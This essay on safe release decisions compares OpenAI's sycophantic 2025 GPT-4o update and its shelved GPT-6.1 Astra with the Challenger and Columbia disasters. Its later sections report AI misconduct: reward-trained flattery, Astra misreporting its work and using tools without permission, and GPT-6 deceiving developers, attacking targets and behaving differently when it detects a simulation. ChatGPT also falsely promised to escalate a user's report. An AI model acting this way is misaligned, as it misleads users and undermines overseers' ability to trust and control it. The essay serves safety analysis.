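A test with no failures gives more information if engineers can measure how close it came to one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this idea to predict what an AI model will do after release. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model will produce a particular harmful response, even if it hasn't done so. They then measure how the highest probability rises as they add queries.

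In a simplified example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of getting instructions for making a poison. Among 1,000 queries the highest chance is one in 100,000, and among 10,000 it is one in 10,000. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of a million queries will have a one-in-100 chance. A firm that had tested only 10,000 queries would probably never have seen a dangerous answer, but it would know to expect a query this risky among a million.

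Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts can predict harmful behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. They tried the method on behaviours including help with dangerous chemistry and a model's attempts to gain power. The method improves on the rule of three, which uses only the fact that nothing went wrong.

The forecast depends on test queries that resemble what people will ask, and someone must specify the harmful behaviour in advance. A factor of 1,000 may also be too small for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, unless the firm tests millions of queries. The method considers one query at a time, so it is better suited to a request for a poison than to a delusion that grows over several weeks of conversation.

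### When a firm can safely learn from its users

The Shuttle group's methods would make no sense for most changes to a drawing app. Its programmers had one customer, who could say exactly what the program should do, but nobody could describe every good answer a chatbot might give, even in 40,000 pages. Users also ask chatbots for things no tester thought of. Quick releases can make a product safer, too, because a firm that needed 15 months to approve a change would take that long to fix a dangerous answer.

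Firms can limit the harm from a change by releasing it gradually. If a new chatbot harms 30 in every million users, releasing it to 1% of 800 million users harms 240 people instead of 24,000, provided the firm notices the harm and withdraws the chatbot before releasing it more widely.

Withdrawing a change works well if the firm learns of the harm quickly and the harm stops when the change does. An annoying reminder and a button that nobody can find both meet these conditions. But withdrawing a change can't help someone who has killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him, or a company whose AI agent has deleted its only copy of a database. A firm also can't take back private messages that strangers have read, or a model that people have downloaded. Withdrawal also works poorly for slow harms, which may build up for a year before anyone notices them.

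Reversing a change can itself also hurt users. When OpenAI replaced a flattering model with a safer one in 2025, some users felt they had lost a friend. A firm that tests a warmer personality for its chatbot should expect some people to be attached to it by the time the firm has results.

Before testing a change, a firm could therefore ask what the worst plausible outcome is and whether switching the change off would undo it. New colours for the drawing app could go straight into an A/B test. A chatbot that discusses medication, or an agent that can delete files, should first go through a process closer to the Shuttle's, in which separate testers try to make it fail and somebody explains each serious failure.

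## Deciding to release when the numbers and the experts disagree

Testers who find a serious problem can prevent harm only if the people who approve the release act on it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT despite doubts among its testers, and withdrew it within days. In January 1986, engineers at the company that built the Space Shuttle Challenger's booster rockets advised against launching it. NASA went ahead with the launch, and all seven people aboard died.

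### Rewarding ChatGPT for thumbs-ups

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI trains such a model to score well on several reward signals at once. For the April version, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its post-mortem published a week after the release.

A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so it is often a useful signal. But people also click thumbs-up on answers that agree with them. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes John Schulman, who worked on OpenAI's 2022 experiments with reward models. Schulman thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who asks the question also rates the answer.

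OpenAI believes the new signal and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. A made-up example shows how that can happen. A user asks about a poor business plan, and the model could give either of two answers:

| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total if thumbs count for 20% | Total if thumbs count for 40% |
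|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

If two changes each moved 20% of the weight from the main signal to users' approval, the honest answer would still score higher than the flattering one when either change was tested alone, but the two changes together would train the model to flatter.

### "Slightly off"

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company picked the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety and A/B tested them on some of its users. A version that staff called HH won. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. As in the example of the 100 chatbots, choosing the version with the most return visits could also mean choosing the one that flattered people most.

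HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

OpenAI describes a vaguer warning, in which some testers said the model "felt" slightly off and some worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which wasn't an explicit part of their testing. If the employees are right, the testers had already identified the problem, and OpenAI could have checked for it within days by giving HH a few hundred bad business plans and wrong opinions and counting how often it approved of them.

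OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its published rules for the model prohibited sycophancy. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI did have safety tests that could block a release until the problem was resolved, but these mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. It used its tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress.

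OpenAI's managers had to decide whether to hold back an update that scored well but that some testers disliked. They released it, and the company later said this was "the wrong call".

Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, finds the mistake easy to understand. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before a release, and most looked good. AI researchers spend their careers improving measurable scores, and it feels risky to overrule those scores on a hunch. Testers can also dislike a model that would serve most people better.

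A good A/B result shouldn't always reassure a firm whose testers are worried about flattery. Suppose one update in ten has a serious flattery problem, and testers say that 60% of the flawed updates and 15% of the sound ones feel off. An update that draws this warning has about a 31% chance of being flawed. Suppose also that 90% of flawed updates win their A/B tests, compared with 60% of sound ones, because users like flattery. If the update also wins its A/B test, that chance rises to 40%. The firm should hold it back if releasing a flawed update would be more than one and a half times as bad as delaying a sound one.

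Nobody at OpenAI could have known the real percentages, because the company had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch, too few to establish how often its testers were right. It could still have asked whether flattery would make users more or less likely to return to HH.

### A rollback to another flattering version

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". On Sunday night OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

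The previous version, GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described its answers as more balanced than HH's, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering, and GG was one of them. The company didn't want to go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding, so hundreds of millions of people a day returned to using GG.

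Rolling back an update is a good safeguard only if the older version is safe. OpenAI's rollback removed the sudden increase in flattery that users noticed, but not the smaller increase that came before it. People who relied on ChatGPT's praise could still get a lot of it until August, when a less flattering model replaced GPT-4o as the default.

Many people in AI suspected that OpenAI had made the chatbot flattering on purpose and changed it back only because users objected. Lambert rejects this and blames errors in training and testing. He says the people who train chatbots' behaviour at the leading companies aren't thinking about retention at all. He may well be right about them, but the managers who approved HH saw how often users came back, so the wish for more return visits could have influenced their decision even if nobody intended to make the chatbot flattering.

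In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to:

- treat deception, invented facts, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B results look good
- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- give testers' judgement more weight in the final decision
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model before its launch
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

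### O-rings and 24 flights a year

NASA decided to launch Challenger after more than four years of warnings about the O-rings in the Shuttle's two booster rockets. These rubber rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints between each booster's segments. Each joint had two, and the second was supposed to hold if the first failed. After the Shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that an O-ring had eroded, although the design did not allow for any erosion.

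The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), from the inquiry into NASA's later Shuttle accident, traces how the agency got used to ring erosion. Engineers analysed the first damage, decided that the joint could tolerate it, and approved further flights. From then on, they took an eroded ring as evidence that the joint was behaving as predicted. When worse erosion appeared and the Shuttle still came home, they came to consider that normal too, widening a range of accepted experience that the board compares to an elastic waistband.

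The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this pattern the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept repeated departures from expected performance as normal. According to the board, engineers knew what was happening to the O-rings but never understood why. Apollo's rule on test failures would have required someone to find the cause after the first ring eroded. On the Shuttle, engineers worked on a permanent repair while the flights continued.

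Engineers saw a stronger warning sign in a launch in January 1985. After three unusually cold nights on the pad, hot gas eroded the first O-ring in a booster joint and reached the second. The engineers realised they needed better data on cold and erosion, but they gave the work low priority because the erosion was within the range they had seen before, the second ring was undamaged, and such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida. That July, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, warned his managers in a memo that a failed joint could kill people.

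NASA's paperwork made the problem look less serious. The agency first gave the joint its highest rating for the consequences of failure, then moved it to the category for parts with a backup. In the month before Challenger's launch, it marked the problem as closed in its reporting system.

NASA also had a growth target. It planned to fly 24 missions a year by 1990, and in 1985 it managed nine. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by William Rogers, found that this goal had put relentless pressure on the agency. Technicians were taking parts from one Shuttle to get another ready. NASA had promised a spacecraft that would fly routinely, and the number of flights was the easiest way to show that it had one. But a flight counted toward the total even if its O-rings had nearly burnt through.

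### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

Challenger's mission was already late, as Gregory, Marcellino and Moyer (2006) describe in *Analysis of NASA’s Post-Challenger Response and Relationship to the Columbia Accident*. NASA first planned the launch for July 1985, then for November, then for late January. It postponed the launch three more times, and on 27 January it called off an attempt because of a problem with a hatch handle. The forecast for the following night was in the twenties Fahrenheit, well below freezing.

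In a teleconference that evening with NASA staff in Alabama and Florida, Thiokol's engineers in Utah recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F, their temperature on the coldest earlier flight. Cold rubber is slow to spring back into shape, and as a booster ignites, the ring has only a fraction of a second to seal a widening gap. In bench tests, a ring that lost contact regained it in 2.4 seconds at 75°F but still hadn't regained it after ten minutes at 50°F.

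NASA's managers attacked the recommendation, and one said he was appalled. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster programme, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He also pointed to a weakness in the engineers' argument. Gas had got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F as well as one at 53°F, so the damage didn't seem to depend on temperature.

The argument was convincing because the participants mostly compared flights on which they had found damage. The Rogers Commission later added the undamaged ones:

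| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 0 |
| Above 65°F | 3 | 16 |

Before the Challenger accident, NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 shuttle flights. Seven of those flights had damage, including the four coldest. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four would be among the seven was about one in 250. Thiokol and NASA had this information, but nobody showed it to the people deciding whether to launch.

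Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague again argued against launching. When asked to quantify the danger, Boisjoly could say only that the cold was "away from goodness". Then a senior executive told Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers voted without the engineers to approve the launch. When Thiokol announced its new position, a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed or had comments, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, refused to sign the approval, and an executive in Utah signed instead.

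The next morning, the air at the launch pad was 36°F, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch. An inspection team examined the ice on the pad, and managers delayed the launch to let more of it melt. A joint in the right-hand booster leaked, and about a minute into the flight a flame came through it and reached the main fuel tank. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch.

### Silenced engineers, or ordinary rules

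The Rogers Commission blamed a flawed decision to launch Challenger. It found that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at NASA's urging, against their engineers' views, to please a major customer. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval didn't know that the engineers had opposed the launch or that the O-rings had such a long history of damage. The commission thought they would probably have waited if they had known.

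After years studying the records, Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the waivers that looked like violations were official procedures, which people had followed carefully. She had expected to find managers breaking rules to keep to the schedule. NASA's managers always questioned contractors aggressively at reviews, and its engineering culture gave little weight to an objection without numbers. Thiokol's engineers had certified earlier flights with eroded O-rings as safe, so their objection to the launch seemed to contradict their own analysis.

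The two accounts suggest different remedies. If senior officials hadn't heard about the engineers' objections, NASA needed better communication. If Vaughan is right, those officials might have heard the objection to launching in the cold, but also heard that years of official reviews had found the erosion acceptable, and launched anyway.

Vaughan explains the years before the launch better. Dozens of people in different offices approved flights with damaged O-rings, and it is hard to believe that all of them knowingly gambled with astronauts' lives. Her account of the teleconference is less convincing, because the review does not seem to have merely followed its usual rules. Boisjoly testified that contractors normally had to show they were ready to fly, but that evening his side had to prove the launch was unsafe, and Lund said much the same.

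The Columbia Accident Investigation Board largely agreed with Vaughan, though its support isn't independent because she worked with the board. It concluded that replacing individuals would not solve NASA's problems but that those individuals were still accountable.

### One in 100, or one in 100,000

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the Shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put the odds at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that, at the managers' odds, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

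By January 1986 the Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the rule of three, that record excluded only loss rates above about one in eight. It was compatible with the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, which gives a 79% chance of surviving 24 flights. The managers' figure had to rest on confidence in the design, and the eroded O-rings were a sign that the design wasn't working as intended.

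Feynman also objected to NASA treating damage as evidence of safety. Officials said that a ring eroded a third of the way to failure had a safety factor of three. He compared this with a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The builders never meant the beam to crack, so the crack doesn't show that the bridge is three times as strong as it needs to be.

Feynman compared continuing to fly the space shuttle to playing Russian roulette, where surviving one shot is little evidence that the next will be safe. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board argues that this comparison can be made only in hindsight, because someone playing Russian roulette knows he may die, while NASA's managers did not think they were taking that kind of risk. The board is right about what the managers believed, but Feynman's point about evidence still holds, because a person who wrongly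 thinks the gun is unloaded also learns little from surviving.

### Proof, evidence and the cost of waiting

At NASA in 1986 and OpenAI in 2025, the launch was set to go ahead unless somebody could make a strong enough case against it. Boisjoly, who said "away from goodness", and the testers, who said "slightly off", were experienced people who could tell that something was wrong but couldn't say how much it mattered. The numbers in favor of launching, such as 24 successful flights or the return rate of HH's users, didn't measure what the experts were worried about.

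NASA's error was less excusable than OpenAI's, because the data that could have settled the argument already existed. OpenAI had no measurements of sycophancy, but it could have produced some, since a company can test a chatbot on thousands of questions within hours, while Thiokol could hardly test full-sized boosters in the cold overnight.

Reversibility should also have affected how much proof each organisation asked for. If p is the chance that a release is unsafe, waiting makes sense when:

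p × harm from an unsafe release > (1 − p) × cost of a needless delay

Suppose losing a Shuttle and its crew is 10,000 times as bad as waiting a day for warmer weather. NASA should then wait if the cold adds more than a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster. Boisjoly and his colleagues could easily have shown that the added risk was that high. NASA instead asked them to prove that the joint would fail, which nobody could do.

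OpenAI had a better reason to release first and correct later. It replaced HH within about four days of its release, and most people whose business plans the chatbot had called brilliant probably suffered nothing worse than embarrassment. But the rollback couldn't undo what users had already done on the chatbot's advice. The company treated a personality change as easily reversible, partly because, as it admits, it hadn't fully recognised how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

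A rule that lets any uneasy expert stop a release also has drawbacks. Many Shuttle anomalies were harmless, and NASA might never have flown if it had waited for every engineer to be satisfied. However, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board notes that NASA did stop launches, sometimes for months, over cracked parts and faulty wiring that NASA considered dangerous. It could have waited over the O-rings too, but it had classified them as a minor problem.

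### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it did worse than the previous version on two kinds of alignment test, which measure how well a model does what people want. It was more deceptive, sometimes misreporting what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, at times using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

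OpenAI shelved its newest model because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company planned to use the same base model for later versions, so it was giving up one release, not the whole project.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives reasons to take OpenAI's decision seriously. OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson also points to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, which counts against the inevitable suspicion that the announcement was a publicity stunt to make the technology look powerful.

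The decision fits what OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o episode. In April 2025 the company was using its deception tests mostly to track progress, but in September 2026 poor results on such tests helped stop a release. OpenAI has also begun to reverse the burden of proof. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, and would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the announcement, calls for structured safety documentation before any such training run continues. The company hopes to develop this into safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries, which would have required Thiokol to show that the joint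 would seal in the cold.

But OpenAI was also under pressure. Its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and technology executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. A model that ignores its instructions can embarrass the company and alarm business customers, whereas flattery can help a company meet a target such as OpenAI's October 2025 goal for daily users.

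GPT-6.1 Astra was also an easier case than HH, because it had failed formal tests. OpenAI's hardest promise was to block launches on qualitative evidence even when the numbers looked good. A better test of that promise would be a chatbot that passes every evaluation and wins its A/B test, even though experienced testers think it is bad for people.

Formal tests can also miss the problem. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1's predecessor, never exceeded its permissions in OpenAI's test. But according to Jackson, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 that GPT-6 had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. GPT-6 invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described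 as real.

OpenAI wrote in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how the company combines fixed tests with monitoring and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, because each method has gaps. NASA's managers, by contrast, concluded from 24 successful flights that the shuttle was reliable.

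Comparing each model with its predecessor can also let standards slip over several releases. Jain referred to a bar, which suggests a fixed standard, but the faults she described were regressions from GPT-6 Astra. If a firm accepted every new model that was no more than 10% worse than the last, the rate of deception could rise to about 2.6 times its original level after ten releases, without any of them failing. NASA approved worsening O-ring damage in much the same way. OpenAI could avoid this by publishing the same limit for every model, as Bell Labs did for its telephone exchanges.

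## Watching for harm once a system is in use

A system that passed every test can still harm people in ways nobody tested for, so its operators have to keep watching for harm after release. They need to decide what counts as harm, find a way to count it, set the level at which they will act, and make a particular person responsible for acting.

Suppose the drawing app has 200,000 users under 16 and has launched its evening reminder. The firm has decided that no more than one in 1,000 of these children, or 200, should be using the app after midnight on a school night. Chance typically moves the nightly count by about 14, so when an analyst finds a count of 260, the excess is almost certainly real. A manager then has to switch off the reminder and find out what happened. If the firm had counted only crashes, nobody would have noticed the children's late-night use. If it had set no limit, 260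 would have looked like a slightly busy night. If no manager had been required to act, the analyst might have reported the number and the reminder might have stayed on.

NASA engineers examined each Space Shuttle after landing, and the agency's rules required them to resolve certain problems before the next launch. In 2003, NASA still lost Columbia to a kind of damage it had been recording for more than 20 years.

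### Falling foam

The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. On 1 February, as Columbia re-entered the atmosphere, superheated air entered the hole and melted the wing's aluminium structure, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary*. The shuttle broke up, and all seven people aboard died.

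The Shuttle's design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris, because even a thumbnail could mark the tiles that protected the craft from heat. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) describes how NASA got used to breaking this rule. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged the tiles, and NASA had to replace more than 300. Over the programme, Shuttles returned with an average of 143 pits in their tiles.

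Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam over one of the fittings that joined the tank to the Shuttle. NASA first saw this ramp lose foam in 1983 and recorded an "in-flight anomaly", which meant somebody had to solve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Staff closed the case after repairing the Shuttle's tiles, and their paperwork didn't mention fixing the cause of the foam loss.

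In 1992 a piece of foam measuring 26 by 10 inches broke off the ramp area. One NASA office called the damage an "accepted flight risk", acknowledging a danger, while another said the foam loss wasn't a safety issue. NASA's managers came to confuse the two judgments, and they also began to treat foam damage as a maintenance job between flights. Each safe landing made the next foam strike easier to accept, as had happened with the O-rings before Challenger.

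A flight in December 1988 should have worried NASA more. Debris from a booster hit Atlantis, and the next day Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robot arm. The commander, Robert Gibson, said the Shuttle looked as if it had been blasted with a shotgun. After landing, engineers counted 707 marks and found one tile missing. A thick aluminium plate happened to lie behind the gap, and Gibson thought the heat might otherwise have burnt through. NASA switched to a better material for the part of the booster that had broken off, but did little to make the Shuttle itself tougher.

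NASA's count of foam losses was also too low. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the left ramp had lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about one in ten. NASA had missed two of the seven until the board asked it to search its old photographs. At the same rate, the 41 flights without usable pictures would have had about four more losses. Five of the seven known losses happened on Columbia, but this doesn't necessarily point to a fault in that Shuttle, because it had carried a suitable camera for longer than most of the others. It got pictures on 26 of its 28 flights, compared with 14 out of 30 for Discovery.

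### The "action" of October 2002

Three months before Columbia's last flight, Atlantis lost a corner of the same ramp, and the foam gouged the insulation on a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended recording the loss as an in-flight anomaly. Managers had recorded every earlier ramp loss they knew about that way, but this time they gave the tank's engineers an "action" to find the cause and propose a remedy. An action didn't have to be finished before the next launch. NASA first set the deadline for after the next flight, then postponed it until after Columbia's.

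At the review for the flight before Columbia's, the manager responsible for the tank argued that the risk was unchanged. NASA's safety office put the chance of the ramp keeping its foam at 99%. To get that figure, the office included the right-hand ramp, which no picture had shown losing foam, and left out three known losses from the left one. If the true rate was one loss in ten flights, the chance of at least one loss on the two flights before the engineers' deadline was about 19%.

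The managers also argued that foam had not yet caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. But most of those flights provide little evidence about the danger of a large piece from the ramp, because NASA and the board between them found only six ramp losses before Columbia's last flight. If each such loss had a 39% chance of destroying the Shuttle, NASA would still have had a 5% chance of getting through all six.

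### A countdown to Node 2

Shuttle managers had a reason to keep flying. NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The station was late and over budget, and the agency feared losing the support of Congress and the White House if it missed the date. To meet it, NASA had to launch ten Shuttle flights in less than 16 months.

NASA's headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the February 2004 target for launching Node 2. Typically, more than half of the slides in the monthly briefings for the agency's head dealt with how many days the programmes had to spare. By December 2002, managers expected to launch between mid-March and mid-April 2004, but they kept the February target. They had already cut back some tests and planned for staff to work through the holidays.

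An in-flight anomaly in October could have delayed the next flight, which had to bring a station crew home before they exceeded their 180-day limit in orbit. Columbia wasn't going to the station, but NASA planned to modify it for station flights as soon as it returned.

Senior managers told the board that they had felt no undue pressure, but many employees said they had. "I wasn't convinced that people were being given enough time," said one worker. The board believed the employees, but concluded only that the deadline "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam. It describes no meeting at which anyone openly chose the date over safety. I find the briefing slides the most telling evidence. They regularly showed NASA's head how many days remained before the deadline, while the people reviewing the foam were using a figure that understated the risk about tenfold.

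### Sixteen days in orbit

Photo analysts noticed the foam strike the day after Columbia's launch. Three tracking cameras might have shown the impact, but one had lost track of the Shuttle, another was out of focus, and the third showed only the top of the wing. The analysts therefore asked a Shuttle manager, Wayne Hale, to seek military images of Columbia in orbit, and he agreed to look into it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests for images during the flight, but NASA's managers declined to have any taken.

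By the first afternoon, before anyone had analysed the strike, managers had decided that it posed no danger and that the analysis could wait until after a holiday weekend. Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend anyway. They estimated that a piece up to 20 inches long had hit the wing at about 510 miles an hour, an estimate that later proved remarkably accurate.

They predicted the damage with a model called Crater, which engineers had checked against debris of up to three cubic inches. The foam was about 400 times that size. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces, and because it did not account for a tougher layer at the bottom of each tile.

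For the front edge of the wing, which was made of a different material, they used a similar model based on tests with ice. It suggested that a strike at more than 15 degrees would break through, and one of their 15 scenarios had the foam hitting the front edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is lighter than ice, they judged that it would not penetrate the front edge, where it had in fact hit, although some of them were uncomfortable with this reasoning.

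Better pictures could have made up for the weakness of the models. Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for heat protection, emailed a manager to ask whether the crew would inspect the wing, and never got an answer. Under NASA's procedures, his group should have become a "Tiger Team" that had defined duties and reported to the Shuttle's managers. Instead it worked with no guidance except the date its results were due.

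The team in charge of the mission was required to meet every day but met only five times in 16 days. On 21 January it discussed the Shuttle's landing weight, a leaking water separator and a jammed camera before it discussed the foam. Its chair, Linda Ham, asked what reasons NASA had given for flying after earlier foam losses. She looked up the argument from October and wrote to her boss, "Rationale was lousy then and still is."

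She was right, and that could have led her to ask for pictures. But Ham was also responsible for preparing the next flight, and most of her questions about the foam were about whether NASA could justify launching that flight. Shuttle managers also assumed that nothing could be done for a damaged Shuttle in orbit, but the board worked out a rescue and repair plan that might have saved the crew. Even a small chance of saving the seven astronauts would have justified taking the pictures.

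The board concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". By culture it meant habits such as relying on past success and making it hard for engineers' concerns to reach those in charge. The history supports the comparison, though it can't be exact. NASA could have replaced the people on Ham's team and still had a bad argument for flying, an office that understated the risk, and engineers who didn't know whom to ask for a photograph.

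### What OpenAI wasn't looking for

NASA had two decades of records on foam, but in early 2025 OpenAI had no count of users in mental distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its investigators searched ChatGPT conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child sexual exploitation material. They weren't yet looking for suicidal thoughts or signs of a breakdown, because the searches were designed to catch people who broke the rules by misusing the chatbot, not people the chatbot was misleading.

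OpenAI had reasons to look for harm to users. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, policy researcher Gretchen Krueger tested how the company's technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She later said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

In March 2025, Sam Altman and other executives received a wave of odd emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no human had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked some of his staff to look into it. OpenAI also published its month-long study with MIT that March, which found that the heaviest users fared worst. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the safety researchers suggested encouraging people to take a break during very long sessions, but weren't sure how hard to push the idea with the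 product team. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI adopted the suggestion months later, after reports of serious harm.

The colleagues' criticism of the study was fair, because the study hadn't randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT more or less. But a reminder to take a break is easy to add and remove, so it needed much less evidence than a claim that heavy use causes loneliness. OpenAI could have A/B tested the reminder while researchers planned a better study.

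*The New York Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Reporters can find only people who come forward or whose families do, so there were probably more cases. The cases don't show how many of these people would have fallen ill without a chatbot.

Individual conversations can show what the chatbot contributed. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) examined more than a million words between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. ChatGPT had encouraged Brooks's belief that the world's fate was in his hands for almost a month. Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, found that the company's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. This suggests that OpenAI could have detected the problem with technology it already had, though Adler's analysis doesn't establish whether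 the company was running those tools on the conversation at the time.

When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. The chatbot falsely replied that it would escalate the conversation for review. A user who believed the reply would have had no reason to report the problem again.

Reporting harm through an official form may not help much either. In *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, describes using an account for an imaginary 13-year-old in Dublin to report harmful answers through OpenAI's form for European users. Twenty reports from one account are too few to measure how often OpenAI ignores people, but a working system should have answered more than one.

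### Estimates from a sample of conversations

After OpenAI released its less flattering model, GPT-5, in August 2025, its safety staff analysed a statistical sample of conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give two of their estimates, and Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports a third:

| What users showed in a given week | Share of users | Number among 800 million |
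|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people may belong to more than one group.

OpenAI deserves credit for counting this and publishing the results. But when signs are this rare, small detection errors can greatly change the estimate. If the method misses half of the users with signs of psychosis or mania and raises no false alarms, the true rate is 0.14%. If it finds all of them but wrongly flags one in 2,000 healthy users, the true rate is only about 0.02%. According to Particle News' *OpenAI says over 1 million people a week discuss suicide with ChatGPT*, OpenAI acknowledges that the measurement has limits, since it designed the detection method itself.

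A weekly figure also leaves the yearly total uncertain. The total could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people show signs of psychosis or mania every week, to about 29 million, if different people do each week.

The estimates are even less useful for judging whether ChatGPT causes psychosis or suicidal thinking. Some people among 800 million would be psychotic or suicidal in any week, whatever software they used. Distress may also lead people to use ChatGPT, and it may help some of them. MyJoyOnline quotes Jason Nagata, a professor who studies young adults' use of technology, as saying that AI can broaden access to mental health support, but also that 0.07% of so many users can be "quite a few people".

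OpenAI would need to compare similar people who used different versions of the chatbot to find out whether it makes people ill. It estimated the rate of illness among users after GPT-5 replaced the flattering GPT-4o, so it can't tell from those estimates whether the rate was higher in the spring. But in April it randomly gave some users a flattering version called HH. If it kept the conversations, it could run the same detection method on those users and on the users who didn't get HH. With a normal rate of 0.07%, about 34,000 users in each group would give OpenAI an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. A short test would still miss delusions that take a month to develop.

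OpenAI used its research to change the chatbot's answers. Particle News reports that more than 170 psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses. In tests about suicide, the newer version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, up from 77%. If the remaining 9% failure rate applied to the 1.2 million people who express suicidal intent each week, about 108,000 of them would get an answer that OpenAI considers wrong. The actual number could be much lower, because testers often choose difficult cases.

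### A small team and millions of messages

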